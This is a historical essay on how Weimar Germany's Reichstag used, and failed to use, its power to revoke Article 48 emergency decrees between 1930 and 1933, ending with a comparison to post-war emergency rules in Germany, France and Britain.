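Harsch argues that after September 1930 the party's leaders understood how great the danger from the Nazis was but misunderstood its nature and sources. On her account, toleration was a strategy, though a bad one, which they chose because they thought holding back was the best way to ward off the danger. She thinks some historians are unfair to describe the party in these years as paralysed and slow to see the threat.

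At the Social Democrats' 1931 congress in Leipzig, Ernst Eckstein, from the party's left wing, complained that nothing remained of democracy and parliamentary government except Article 48. Many Social Democrats shared this view. Paul Hertz replied by asking why, in that case, the only positive demand of Eckstein's allies was to recall the Reichstag. This did not really answer the complaint, since Eckstein's side could want the Reichstag recalled because it had stopped using its powers. Hertz had a stronger argument if he meant that a recalled Reichstag would contain the same 107 Nazis and leave the party with the same choice.

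### The votes

The Communists, the Nazis and the German Nationalists each moved to revoke the finance decree of 26 July 1930, which had reinstated the measures the Reichstag had revoked earlier that month. The Reichstag sent their motions to committee in October and rejected them in December. On 6 December it also voted 292 to 254 against revoking a newer decree. At least 29 of the 254 votes for revocation must have come from outside the three parties, so the government was also losing support in the centre and on the moderate right.

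The index to the minutes, published by the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek, gives figures for this vote and the main ones that followed.

| Emergency decree | Date of vote | For revocation | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and finance, 1 December 1930 | December 1930 | 254 | 292 |
| All decrees since 10 February 1931 | October 1931 | 233 | 335 |
| Economy and finance, 5 June 1931 | October 1931 | 233 | 334 |
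| State and municipal budgets, 24 August 1931 | October 1931 | 237 | 321 |
| Economy, finance and political violence, 6 October 1931 | October 1931 | 246 | 302 (20 abstained) |
| Economy, finance and internal peace, 8 December 1931 | February 1932 | 252 (against sending to committee) | 289 (for sending to committee) |

Taking 143 Social Democrats away from the government's side would have reversed every one of these results.

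In October 1931 the Nazis and German Nationalists first asked the Reichstag to revoke every emergency decree issued since February, then moved to revoke individual decrees in case that failed. The first motion lost by 102 votes, and the motion against the newest decree lost by 56. Compared with the first vote, 13 more members supported revocation and 20 abstained. Some members evidently would not revoke all the decrees at once but were prepared to reject a particular one, or at least not to vote to keep it.

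The Social Democrats tried instead to amend that decree. Breitscheid and his colleagues introduced a bill with proposals on unemployment, pensions and the courts, among other things. This was broadly compatible with their policy of toleration, since an amendment could remove the worst provisions without presenting Hindenburg with a demand for revocation. But passing a bill took time, and the Reichstag rarely sat.

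In the last vote in the table, the Reichstag sent the motions against the December 1931 decree and a Nazi motion to revoke every decree since July 1930 to committee, without deciding on them. In May 1932 the Communists moved to revoke a long list of decrees going back to that of 26 July 1930. The index lists two sittings at which these motions came up but gives no result.

### Fewer sittings, more decrees

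The Reichstag adjourned at the end of March 1931 and did not meet again until 13 October. The index lists 30 emergency decrees dated between 28 March and 10 October, one of which only repealed an earlier decree. Anyone who wanted to revoke the decree of 5 June had to wait more than four months for a vote. By then the government had collected the taxes and cut the benefits.

Many of these decrees were responses to a sudden crisis. The Darmstädter und Nationalbank, one of Germany's largest banks, collapsed in July, and between 13 July and 6 August Hindenburg signed 18 decrees, mostly on banks, currency and capital leaving the country. Parliament could hardly have debated each decree before the banks reopened, but it could have met in August to review them.

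The Reichstag, not the president, decided on these adjournments, and the majority that wanted to avoid revoking decrees had good reason to avoid voting on them too. When Hindenburg issued another large decree on 8 December 1931, the Nazis and Communists tried to have the house recalled. The Southland Times' *Dr. Bruening Scores* (1931), based on a telegram from Berlin, reported that a Reichstag committee refused and described this as a gain for Brüning. The house did not take up the decree until late February, eleven weeks after Hindenburg signed it.

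The lawyer Hans Schneider (1953) counted the laws for each of these years, but the decrees only for the last two years. The 1930 figure for decrees below is the sum of the two of 16 July and the three later ones in the index. Schneider's article on the Enabling Act has the same title as Morsey's later collection of documents.

| Year | Emergency decrees | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Sittings |
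|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 42 | 34 | Just over 40 |
| 1932 | 60 | 5 | 13 |

Writers often give 44 decrees for 1931, but Schneider's 42 seems the better figure, since the index also lists 42, two of which only repealed older decrees. Such counts are crude because a decree on the coinage counts the same as one that rewrote social insurance. They also don't reflect a change that Schneider considers important, which is that the decrees increasingly authorised the cabinet to make further rules on its own, including rules that altered the law. A Reichstag member who wanted to undo a policy might have to find the decree, the powers it granted and the rules that ministers had made under them.

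Decrees could also stay in force for years, and Article 48 did not require anyone to review them. In March 1931 Hindenburg repealed seven that Ebert had issued in 1923 and 1924, including one on minting coins during the great inflation.

### 12 September 1932

Hindenburg forced Brüning out at the end of May 1932 and replaced him with Franz von Papen, a conservative with hardly any support in the Reichstag. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 4 June. On 20 July, while there was no Reichstag, he used Article 48 to put Papen in charge of Prussia in place of its elected ministers, which removed one of the main reasons for toleration. Breitscheid later moved to revoke this decree, and Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Preußen* lists his motion. The new Reichstag never voted on the motion because it sat only twice.

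The election of 31 July had also given the Nazis and Communists a combined majority, with 230 and 89 of the 608 seats. They could pass a revocation demand without the Social Democrats, who in any case had no wish to protect Papen.

Papen enacted his economic programme through decrees that the Reichstag could revoke. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1932*, the decree of 4 September gave businesses tax vouchers to encourage growth and hiring. A second decree the next day let employers who took on more workers cut pay by up to 20 per cent for the 31st to 40th hours of the week.

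The Reichstag met on 12 September to hear a statement by the government. The Karlsruher Zeitung's *Der Reichstag aufgelöst* (1932) says members expected Papen to speak, the parties to debate for a few days, and the president to dissolve the house before it could vote. But Ernst Torgler, for the Communists, proposed voting first on revoking the decree of 4 September and on a motion of no confidence. A single objection would have blocked his proposal. Everyone expected one from the German Nationalists, who supported Papen, but none came. The newspaper reports speculation that they wanted to let the government dissolve the house even sooner.

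If that was the plan, it went badly. The Reichstag adjourned for half an hour at the Nazis' request, and Papen received the dissolution order during the break. He returned with the red folder that traditionally held such orders, a few seconds after Hermann Göring, the Nazi president of the Reichstag, had reopened the sitting. Göring announced the vote. Papen raised his hand, and Göring deliberately looked past him. When Papen asked aloud for the floor, Göring told him that he could not have it during a vote. Papen put the order on Göring's desk, Göring pushed it away, and the ministers walked out.

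The house then passed both motions in a single vote, by 512 to 42 with 5 abstentions, though some reports that day gave 513 to 32. Göring read out the order dissolving the Reichstag only after the vote. Its stated reason was that "the danger exists that the Reichstag will demand the revocation of my emergency decree".

Hindenburg's July 1930 dissolution order referred to a vote that the Reichstag had taken by the time Brüning read the order out. The September 1932 order gave only the possibility of a vote as its reason. Hindenburg was now treating the likely use of a constitutional right as a danger that justified a new election. Each order protected a different decree from the Reichstag, so the government could argue that Article 25's limit on repeated dissolution did not apply.

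### Who was right about the vote

Göring argued that the dissolution order was worthless, because the chancellor and interior minister who had countersigned it had just lost the Reichstag's confidence and so were no longer in office. He called another sitting for the next day. The government replied that the Reichstag had been dissolved when Papen handed over the order, whether or not anyone had read it aloud, so the vote was invalid.

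The government also cited the constitution's rule that ministers could speak at any time, even outside the agenda. Göring replied that voting had already begun. But after Papen asked for the floor, Göring had asked the house to agree to a roll call, and according to the government the Reichstag could not decide on a roll call once voting was open. If so, Göring's request implied that voting had not started when Papen tried to speak.

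This was a strong argument about the vote, but Göring's case on the dissolution was weak whatever the order of events. The ministers had countersigned before anyone voted, and a chancellor who lost a confidence vote had a duty to resign but did not lose his office immediately. The Social Democrats and the Centre both accepted at once that the Reichstag was dissolved, although they had no sympathy for Papen. Göring gave way the next morning in the committee that guarded parliament's rights between Reichstags, conceding that a defeated chancellor could still countersign while he had the president's confidence. He still insisted that the votes were valid, and said he doubted whether the reason given for the dissolution fitted the spirit of the constitution. He was probably right about the reason.

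The dispute over the vote's validity made little practical difference. The government's official told the same committee that no decision on revocation existed, and Hindenburg did not revoke the decree. Even a valid demand would have left revocation to him. The decree of 4 September was still law in December, when members of the next Reichstag were again trying to change it. Papen remained chancellor after losing the vote by more than twelve to one, though Weimarer Republik e.V. calls the result a severe setback for him, if legally immaterial.

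That evening Papen gave the speech on the radio instead. The Spectator's *Exit the Reichstag* (1932) called the dissolution "expected, but not inevitable", since skilful tactics by the Nazis and the Centre might have left Papen without an excuse. But it accepted that a Reichstag which censured the government had to be dissolved if Hindenburg was resolved to carry out the economic programme. In the same issue, The Spectator expected the government to observe the forms of the constitution. The government did so, and the election took place on 6 November, within the 60-day limit. The new Reichstag met on 6 December, so for twelve weeks no Reichstag was sitting to demand the revocation of a decree.

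### December 1932: a partial success

Three days before the new Reichstag met, Hindenburg replaced Papen with General Kurt von Schleicher, Papen's defence minister. Schleicher had no majority either, but he sought support among the parties and trade unions, and for a few days the Reichstag achieved results.

In December 1932 the Reichstag repealed the second part of Papen's decree of 4 September, which had given the government power to change social policy. Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Sozialpolitik allgemein* shows that the Nazis, the Centre, the Social Democrats and the Bavarian People's Party all submitted proposals against it. The Reichstag chose the Centre's bill and finished all three readings by 9 December. The bill became law on 17 December, and the president did not dissolve the Reichstag over it.

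The government also gave up some of the summer's harshest measures. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the withdrawal of the decrees against political terror, along with the special courts for political offenders and the death penalty for killing someone in a political attack. It expected an amnesty to free between 15,000 and 20,000 prisoners. A new presidential decree "for the preservation of internal peace" followed on 19 December and appears in Kurt Häntzschel's collection of the political decrees.

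The change to the September decree and the other withdrawals are the best evidence in these years that the Reichstag could still make a government retreat, but the revocation power had very little to do with them. The Reichstag changed the September decree through an ordinary statute, and the chancellor made the other withdrawals because he wanted to stay on good terms with the parties. A confident government with Hindenburg's full backing might have responded to the Centre's bill by dissolving the Reichstag, as Papen had done in response to Torgler's motion.

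The success was also incomplete, because the law amended part of Papen's decree and left the rest in force. Motions to revoke the welfare cuts of 14 June 1932 went to committee, but the Reichstag had stopped sitting by the time the committee reported back. It had adjourned on 9 December after three sittings, leaving its president and the Council of Elders, a committee of party representatives, to decide when it should return. It did not meet again before it was dissolved on 1 February 1933, two days after Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor. The index entry on the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's page for this Reichstag lists nothing between the adjournment and the dissolution.

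### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February 1933, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended until further notice all seven basic rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend. Its form followed earlier emergency decrees, including those of 26 September 1923 and 20 July 1932, an observation that Raithel and Strenge (2000) trace to a 1968 study. The Reichstag could demand the decree's revocation, as with any other, but no Reichstag met until 21 March, and by then the police had used the decree to arrest many of its Communist members.

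After the election of 5 March, the government's opponents no longer had enough seats to revoke a decree. The Nazis and their nationalist allies won 340 of the 647 seats. The other parties won 307, so they would have fallen short of a majority even if every Communist had been free to attend and the Centre had voted with them. The government had a majority of its own for the first time since 1930, and the Reichstag's right to revoke decrees was useless because most members did not want to use it.

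Hitler wanted more than decrees that needed Hindenburg's signature. According to Schneider, the interior ministry began in February with the enabling acts of 1923 as its model, and the plan then grew. The final bill let the cabinet pass laws without the Reichstag for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution, and gave the cabinet control of the budget, borrowing and treaties. It kept the old condition that the powers would end if another government replaced the present one. Unlike the 1923 acts, it gave the Reichstag no right to have the cabinet's measures revoked.

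Hitler needed the Centre's votes to reach the two-thirds majority the bill required, which gave the party a last chance to bargain over the Fire Decree. Brüning, still a Centre deputy, later recalled drafting an amendment that would have restored civil and political liberties. He said the idea came from Oberfohren, the German Nationalist who had signed many of the revocation motions against Brüning's own decrees. The German Nationalists were to introduce the amendment, but 22 of their members threatened to join the Nazis if the party did.

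The Centre then asked for a letter promising to undo the parts of the Fire Decree that restricted civil liberties. By Brüning's account, Hitler and his interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, agreed to this orally and said that the letter was on its way. When it did not arrive, they assured Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's leader, that someone had already delivered it to the Kroll Opera, where the Reichstag was meeting, but no one had.

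Brüning placed these exchanges between the bill's readings on 23 March. Schneider thinks they more likely took place during the three-hour break after Hitler's speech, because the second reading took only about three minutes and the third about one. Kaas announced the Centre's support in the debate after the break, and the party could hardly turn back after that. The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act that evening by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The Fire Decree, which Morsey treats as the precondition for that vote, stayed in force until 1945.

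## Why the 1930 vote did not restrain later decrees

In July 1930 the Reichstag revoked two emergency decrees, but the government reinstated most of their contents within eight days. The next Reichstag never passed a demand to revoke any of Brüning's decrees, although the parties that had voted for revocation in July now held a majority. These two failures may have different explanations.

Writers have blamed the constitution's rules, the parties, Hindenburg and his advisers, and the weakness of legislatures in general. Some of these explanations are compatible. Rossiter argues for the first three at different points in the same book, without quite saying how much each mattered.

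### Gaps in the rules

Losing the vote barely delayed the government because the rules let Hindenburg both dissolve the Reichstag and reissue the decrees it had revoked. If he could only have dissolved the house, the government would have had to do without its new taxes until October or break the law. If he could only have reissued the decrees, the same 236 members could have revoked the new one a few days later. The decree of 26 July also had no end date, so its opponents had to win another vote to end it.

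Rossiter calls the president's free power to dissolve the Reichstag, with no parliamentary oversight until the next one met, "a fatal mistake, perhaps the cardinal defect" of the constitution. He considers the idea that a new Reichstag could undo what the president had decreed in the meantime "a rank delusion". He blames Brüning for first combining this power with Article 48, and adds that Brüning refused to listen to complaints from the committee that sat between Reichstags.

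This account is convincing for July 1930, when the government got its way without breaking the letter of the constitution, but less so for 1931. That year a majority voted against revoking Brüning's decrees, so he kept them without dissolving the Reichstag or reissuing anything. The same rules had also led to a prompt revocation in December 1921. "Delusion" is too strong a word for the autumn of 1930, when the new Reichstag could have revoked the finance decree if the Social Democrats had wanted it to. The rules affected the Social Democrats' choice only through what they expected to happen after a revocation.

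### What lawyers made of the reissued decree

In September 1930 Hensel examined the new decree by considering two hypothetical cases, each without one of the facts that made it unusual. In the first, the Reichstag's term had run out and the financial crisis came to a head before the next one met. Hensel thought the president could then have decreed taxes, because "order" in Article 48 included the working of the economy and the public finances. (Freymuth, a critic, had denied this in the Berliner Tageblatt at the end of July.) In the second, the Reichstag was still sitting and had let the decree stand. Hensel saw no serious objection there either, since a parliament that chooses not to use its rights can't complain that someone has violated them.

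In the real case, the Reichstag had rejected this very course, and the government had dissolved it and gone ahead. Hensel therefore treated the dissolution and the decree as parts of one act. He asked whether the executive could use a gap between parliaments that it had itself created to impose a policy the Reichstag had openly refused. He thought the framers had never meant emergency measures as a remedy for an inactive parliament, and would have written the revocation paragraph differently if they had foreseen such a use.

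Preuß had died five years earlier, but his theory of the article supports the same conclusion. Endo shows that in 1923 Preuß adopted a definition from Schmitt's book on dictatorship, which compared emergency power to self-defence against an opponent who does not keep to the law. A Reichstag that votes down a tax is acting lawfully, so it could hardly be the opponent under this definition. A government lawyer could reply, however, that the measures were aimed at the deficit rather than at the Reichstag.

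Hensel accepted that judges might have to respect the president's judgment of what an emergency required. But he thought this settled only what a court could review, and that the president still had to ask what the constitution allowed him to do. He therefore refused to dismiss any of these doubts on the ground that the judgment was the president's alone.

### Why no court set a limit

An article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2021) lists the lack of a constitutional court with clear powers of review as a shortcoming of the Weimar Constitution. Germany had a State Court (Staatsgerichtshof), but Article 19 limited its ordinary work to disputes within a state, between states, or between a state and the national government. The majority of 18 July could not ask the court to enforce their vote against the president. They could only have impeached him, which they lacked the votes to do.

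The reissued decree reached the State Court anyway, through a dispute over drinks taxes that Caldwell (1997) describes in *Popular Sovereignty and the Crisis of German Constitutional Law*. The decree let state governments issue their own emergency decrees to raise local taxes, and Saxony used this power to tax beer and other drinks more heavily. The Economic Party, in full the Party of the German Middle Class, argued that Saxony had exceeded its authority. The party had belonged to Brüning's government when Hindenburg signed the decree.

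The State Court ruled on 5 December 1931, more than sixteen months after the decree took effect. It said that an emergency decree required a serious threat to public order, which could be economic, and that the measures had to be temporary and suited to removing the threat. The court had applied these conditions to the states' decrees. It remarked that they could be held to apply to the president's as well, but said it did not need to pursue the matter because there was plainly an emergency and the government was dealing with it. Although the case concerned the reissued decree, none of the conditions addressed whether parliament had already rejected the measure, which Hensel considered the most important fact.

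The judges had been stricter with state governments. In 1925 the State Court upheld emergency decrees that Prussia had issued during a week's recess of its parliament, but it insisted that it could examine whether such decrees were urgent and necessary. In March 1929 it struck down a Prussian decree extending the state's monopoly on coal and oil to a new area, because the decree made a lasting rule, which was a matter for the legislature. The court could have used this reasoning against many of Brüning's decrees. But in another case decided on 5 December 1931, it let the government of Mecklenburg-Strelitz use powers from a presidential decree to merge a small, struggling municipality into a larger one, although it is hard to see how a merger was temporary.

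Caldwell attributes much of this difference to the politics of the judges, many of whom trusted the president but distrusted the elected legislature. Heinrich Triepel, an eminent conservative professor, wanted courts to strike down arbitrary statutes and review ordinary government decrees for reasonableness, a bold position at the time. Yet he exempted the president's emergency measures under Article 48 because they were "highly political". The Reichsgericht had spent the 1920s widening property owners' right to compensation, at great cost to the cities. When a presidential decree of June 1931 barred claims arising from building plans, the court upheld it and conceded that its own rulings had burdened the cities.

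The judges' conservatism was only one reason. Gerhard Anschütz and Richard Thoma, two of the leading democratic jurists, wanted the Reichstag to control the executive, with the courts in a secondary role. This was a respectable view for a democrat, but it depended on the Reichstag being in session and willing to act.

The State Court did set one limit in October 1932, when it ruled on Papen's takeover of Prussia. It accepted that the president could put a commissioner in charge of the state, but held that the commissioner could not replace Prussia's representatives in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states. Rossiter thinks the judges could have done much better if they had been "a little braver". But Papen had already been running Prussia for three months when they ruled. In December 1931, even a brave ruling on the finance decree would have come after more than a year of tax collection.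 A court could therefore have made revocation effective only if it could act within days.

### Parties that could revoke but could not govern

Without a court to help them, the parties had to protect the revocation power themselves. Rossiter blames an "irresponsible" Reichstag for leaving a vacuum that Article 48 filled. In his view, no majority would pass the harsh measures the crisis required, so Brüning had no choice but to decree them. Werner Conze similarly argued, in his chapter of Matthias and Morsey's *Das Ende der Parteien 1933* (1960), that in the spring of 1930 the party leaders lacked the insight and strength to hold a coalition together as the depression set in. He concluded that party government had put itself out of action before Hitler destroyed it. He attributed this partly to the parties' origins under the empire, when they did not form governments.

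The Communists and Nazis made this problem worse because they used parliament without wanting it to work. Rossiter calls their shift from uprisings to winning seats and harassing the republic from within a "new technique of revolution", citing Watkins's *Failure of Constitutional Emergency Powers under the German Republic* (1939).

The July majority fits this account well. It had no budget of its own, and the German Nationalists in it wanted more government by decree. The Reichstag could end a tax by demanding that the decree be revoked, but the state would still need the money. Members who disagreed about where to find it could vote together for revocation, and no rule required them to propose an alternative.

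But the parties' failure was partly a result of the rules. Brüning's supporters and the Social Democrats together had more than enough votes to pass a compromise on taxes. However, Brüning already had Hindenburg's permission to decree the taxes, so he had much less reason to make concessions than a chancellor without Article 48. The Social Democrats later had a reason to avoid compromise too, because they could let a decree stand without voting for its cuts. On 18 October 1930 Brüning won a vote of confidence in the Reichstag by 318 to 236, so a majority was prepared to keep him in office even though it would not enact his programme.

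Conze also conceded that the Reichstag could still have great influence under Brüning, and that only the election of July 1932 allowed the Nazis and Communists to paralyse it completely. This seems right, since the Reichstag was still passing laws in 1931. But its largest democratic party had come to prefer bargaining over decrees rather than voting on bills, and the question is why that party gave up revocation as a bargaining tool.

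### An illustration of the choice

*Resisting democratic backsliding* (Choudhry, 2018) draws on the political scientist Barry Weingast's idea of a self-enforcing constitution, which lasts because political opponents gain more from competing within it than from bringing it down. One can similarly ask whether the members with the deciding votes on a single power stood to gain from using it.

Suppose that a party's votes will decide whether the Reichstag revokes a decree. Let *p* be the chance that revocation really ends the measure, and *V* the value to the party of ending it. Let *q* be the chance that the president responds by dissolving the house, and *C* the cost to the party of an election. The party gains from revoking if

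*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are meant to resemble the Social Democrats' position, but only the direction of the changes comes from the historical record.

| Situation | *p* | *V* | *q* | *C* | *p* × *V* | *q* × *C* | Revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July 1930 vote | 0.7 | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 30 | Yes |
| After the September 1930 election | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 150 | 30 | 135 | No |
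| After the election, if the law banned reissue | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9 | 150 | 90 | 135 | No |
| After the election, if the law banned dissolution over a revocation | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 30 | 0 | Yes |

Before the vote, the party had some reason to expect success, since Ebert had complied with the only earlier demand. It knew from the newspapers that Brüning had permission to dissolve the Reichstag, but it could hope he was bluffing. After July it knew that he was not, and that a revoked decree could return within days. The September election then made another election far more dangerous, because the Nazis might gain still more seats. The party could therefore rationally revoke a decree in July and refuse to revoke a very similar one in October, even though its opinion of the taxes, *V*, is the same in every row.

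With these numbers, only the rise in *C* is enough by itself to reverse the decision, since 0.6 × 150 is 90, more than the original benefit of 70. The rise in *q* alone gives 0.9 × 50, or 45, which is still below 70, and the fall in *p* alone leaves the two sides level at 30. If the Social Democrats saw things roughly this way, the Nazi vote did more than the reissue to deter the Reichstag from revoking later decrees, though the dissolution gave the Nazis their early election.

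The Nazis, by contrast, expected to gain seats in a new election, so their *C* was negative. If they valued an election at 100, then *q* × *C* was −90, and voting to revoke was worthwhile even if it had no chance of ending the decree. This may be why they made so many revocation demands. The threat of dissolution discouraged the parties that feared an election, which by 1931 were mostly the republic's supporters.

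The formula leaves out losses that did not depend on an election, such as the risk to the Social Democrats' coalition in Prussia. If that risk counted as a loss of 40, the party in the last row of the table would leave the decree alone, because revoking it would gain the party only 30. Any concessions that the party had won in a decree also lowered the value of revoking it.

### A president who wanted to rule without parliament

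Another view is that this mattered little, because Hindenburg and his advisers would have got round any rule. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher, whose study of the republic's dissolution appeared in 1955, was Conze's main opponent here. Bracher argued that people around the president and in the army had wanted a government independent of parliament before Müller's coalition fell, and that the parties' difficulties gave them their opportunity. Stirk's *Hugo Preuss, German Political Thought and the Weimar Constitution* defends the original design, arguing that Preuß had good democratic reasons for an elected president and that the later trouble came from reinterpreting the office against his intentions.

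The evidence is strongest for 1932. According to Rossiter, Hindenburg planned to dissolve the Reichstag repeatedly until elections produced a majority that would accept his chosen chancellor. He had already shown that he could do without a chancellor whom the Reichstag accepted. Brüning won a Reichstag vote by 287 to 257 on 9 May 1932, but resigned three weeks later because Hindenburg refused to sign a decree dividing up bankrupt estates in the east among the unemployed. Hindenburg regarded the decree as "agrarian bolshevism". He could stop an emergency decree by not signing it, whereas the Reichstag had failed to stop the finance decrees in 1930 even with a majority vote.

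The evidence from 1930 is more mixed. Hindenburg had prepared the dissolution before the vote, which suggests little respect for the result. But he revoked the decrees the same day, and the election took place within the 60-day limit, as it did after each later dissolution. Brüning then spent almost two years winning votes in the Reichstag, which would hardly have been necessary if the president had been determined to ignore parliament.

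Hindenburg and his ministers usually looked for loopholes rather than openly breaking the rules. They apparently chose even the stated reason for the September 1932 dissolution with the limit on repeated dissolution in mind. A clearer rule might therefore have restrained them, at least for a time. Papen's takeover of Prussia is evidence against this, since the State Court found part of what followed unlawful. The claim that Hindenburg would have evaded any rule is thus unproven for 1930, but it becomes more believable for later years, as he grew less dependent on parliament.

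### Whether any legislature could have done better

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a case that ordinary law can't foresee. On this view, someone has to decide whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and an assembly divided among hostile parties is badly placed to do so. In 1931 he described the president as a "neutral, mediating, regulating, and conserving" power above the parties, chosen by the whole people, who should govern through Article 48 if parliament broke down. Schmitt was himself involved in these disputes, and represented the national government in the Prussian case in 1932.

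The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule revived part of this argument in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), without sharing Schmitt's hostility to liberal democracy. They argue that legislators act slowly, know less than the executive and find it hard to coordinate, so in a crisis they hand power to the executive, and statutes meant to limit it have little effect. But Posner and Vermeule do not think this leads to tyranny, because presidents still need public support and must win elections. A president may also accept limits voluntarily to gain trust.

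The banking decrees of summer 1931 are good evidence for the view that legislatures lack the speed and information to handle emergencies, since no parliament could have written them in time. July 1930 is poor evidence for it, because the Reichstag was in session, had debated the taxes for weeks, and voted to revoke the decrees two days after they appeared. It had the necessary speed and information, but the president could dissolve it. Other legislatures have also ended emergency powers, as South Korea's National Assembly did within hours in December 2024.

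Weimar also shows a weakness in the political check that Posner and Vermeule rely on. In September 1930 the voters punished the parties of Brüning's government, but the finance decree stayed in force, and Brüning stayed in office because he owed his position to Hindenburg. Papen remained in office for two months after his crushing defeat in the Reichstag. Hindenburg faced the voters in April 1932, but his main opponent was Hitler, and the Social Democrats and the Centre supported Hindenburg, so many voters who disliked government by decree had no safe way to vote against it. Public opinion can replace a legal limit only if the person who signs the decrees suffers some consequence for losing public support.

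Milder sceptics put their trust in habits of restraint. Choudhry quotes the American political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who wrote in 2016 that a well-designed constitution is not enough without strong informal norms. Rossiter similarly suggests that the "men of Massachusetts" might have made a success of Article 48. This is partly true, since Ebert complied in 1921 with a rule he could probably have evaded. But it is hard to separate norms from design. Franz Neumann and Otto Kirchheimer had practised law under the Weimar Republic before going into exile. Choudhry shows that in wartime reports for the American government, they and their colleague Herbert Marcuse still thought a constitution could help by giving the main social groups parties through which to compete.

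### Whether a ban on reissue or dissolution would have changed 1931

A ban on reissue would have mattered most in July 1930. The government needed the money, and without a second decree it would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats, wait for the new Reichstag, or break the law openly. It might still have avoided the ban by dissolving the Reichstag before it could revoke the first decree, as Ebert did in March 1924 and Hindenburg tried to do in September 1932, because then it would not have needed to reissue anything. The government could also have argued that the decree of 26 July was a new measure, since it contained a budget and insurance reforms. Someone would have had to rule on that claim, and judging by its record, the State Court would probably have accepted it.

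The Reichstag revoked no decrees in 1931, so a ban on reissuing revoked decrees would never have applied directly. It could have helped only by giving members more confidence that revocation would last. In the illustration, that added confidence raises *p* to 0.9, but the Social Democrats still refuse to revoke because an election is too dangerous. They would revoke only if *C* fell below 100. The real threshold is unknowable, but the ban would not have made the party less afraid of the Nazis.

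A ban on dissolution would probably have changed more. Rossiter compares Article 48 with the French law of 1878 on the state of siege, under which the army took over police powers. France's parliament passed the law a year after President MacMahon had dissolved the Chamber of Deputies, hoping for a more monarchist one. If parliament was adjourned, the president could declare a state of siege, but the chambers met automatically two days later, and the measure ended if they disagreed about keeping it. After a dissolution, he could not declare one until the elections were over, except in a foreign war, and then he had to recall parliament as soon as possible. MacMahon's action had also made dissolution so unpopular that later presidents stopped using it. Rossiter wonders how different Article 48's history might have been if dissolving the Reichstag had been equally impossible in practice.

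The comparison has limits, since the French law did not let anyone decree taxes. But a similar rule in Germany would have prevented Hindenburg from issuing the decree of 26 July. Even a rule that merely kept the old Reichstag in office until the new one met would have made reissuing the decree much less useful, because members could have revoked the second decree as quickly as the first, instead of nobody being able to vote on it for 79 days.

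With such a rule in 1931, the Social Democrats could have threatened to revoke a decree without risking an election. They would probably have used the threat to get better terms, and they might not have agreed to a recess of more than six months. They would have been less likely to revoke the main decrees outright, because they still wanted to keep Brüning in office and preserve their coalition in Prussia, and they had no majority for another budget. The most plausible result is decrees with somewhat milder cuts and more parliamentary supervision.

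No rule about revocation could have ended the depression, produced a coalition that agreed on taxes, or stopped people voting for the Nazis. A ban on dissolution might have delayed the Nazis' gains, since the next regular election was not due until 1932. But after July 1932, the Nazis and Communists had a majority between them and could have revoked every decree without being able to form a government together. If the president could not dissolve that Reichstag, Germany might have kept it for up to four years.

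## Rules written after 1945 in Germany, France and Britain

West Germany's founders had to stop a president from dissolving parliament at will, while still allowing a parliament that could not govern to be replaced. France and Britain later wrote their own emergency rules. The German and French constitutions and Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* each fixed some of the weaknesses of Article 48 but not others.

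| | Germany, state of defence | France, Article 16 | Britain, 2004 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the emergency powers | Parliament, by two-thirds | The president | Ministers or the monarch in Council |
| Vote needed to continue | None | None | Both houses, within seven days |
| Fixed expiry | None | None | 30 days, renewable |
| Vote that ends them | Both chambers | None | Both houses |
| Dissolution meanwhile | Barred | Barred for the National Assembly | Allowed |

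### Germany: dissolution without a free hand

The Parliamentary Council wrote the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, in Bonn between September 1948 and May 1949. One of its members, Paul Löbe, had been presiding over the Reichstag when Brüning read out the dissolution order in July 1930. With Weimar in mind, the council limited the president's role in choosing a chancellor and dissolving the new parliament, the Bundestag. It also left out any general power to issue emergency decrees, although an expert draft of August 1948 had included one.

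Under Article 63 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (WIPO, official English translation), the Bundestag elects the chancellor. If nobody wins a majority of all members, the president has seven days either to appoint the candidate with the most votes or to dissolve the Bundestag. Under Article 68, a chancellor who asks for a vote of confidence and does not get a majority of all members may propose a dissolution. The president then has 21 days to grant it, but loses the right to do so if the Bundestag elects another chancellor first.

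The defeat of 18 July 1930 would not have been enough for a dissolution under these rules, because Brüning lost a vote on his decrees, not a confidence vote he had requested. He could still have requested one and lost it. Willy Brandt in 1972, Helmut Kohl in 1982 and Gerhard Schröder in 2005 all arranged such defeats to get early elections, and the Federal Constitutional Court let the last two dissolutions stand. Olaf Scholz, by contrast, really had lost his majority in December 2024. Article 68 therefore takes the initiative away from the president, but a chancellor who wants an early election can still get one if the president cooperates. No president has dissolved the Bundestag under Article 63.

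A later change probably matters more for emergency powers. Since 1976 the old Bundestag has kept all its powers until the new one meets. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag amended the constitution more than three weeks after voters had elected its successor. The rule leaves no interval without a parliament like the one that protected the second finance decree in 1930.

Article 81 was the council's answer to a parliament that will neither replace the chancellor nor pass his bills. It works in stages:

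1. The chancellor loses a vote of confidence, and the president does not dissolve the Bundestag.
2. The Bundestag rejects a bill that the government has declared urgent, or that the chancellor had tied to the confidence vote.
3. The government asks the president to declare a "legislative emergency" for that bill, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, consents.
4. If the Bundestag rejects the bill again, passes it in a form the government calls unacceptable, or fails to pass it within four weeks, the bill becomes law with the Bundesrat's consent.

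The government can use the same procedure for other bills for six months. After that, there cannot be another legislative emergency under the same chancellor. No law made this way may amend or suspend the Basic Law.

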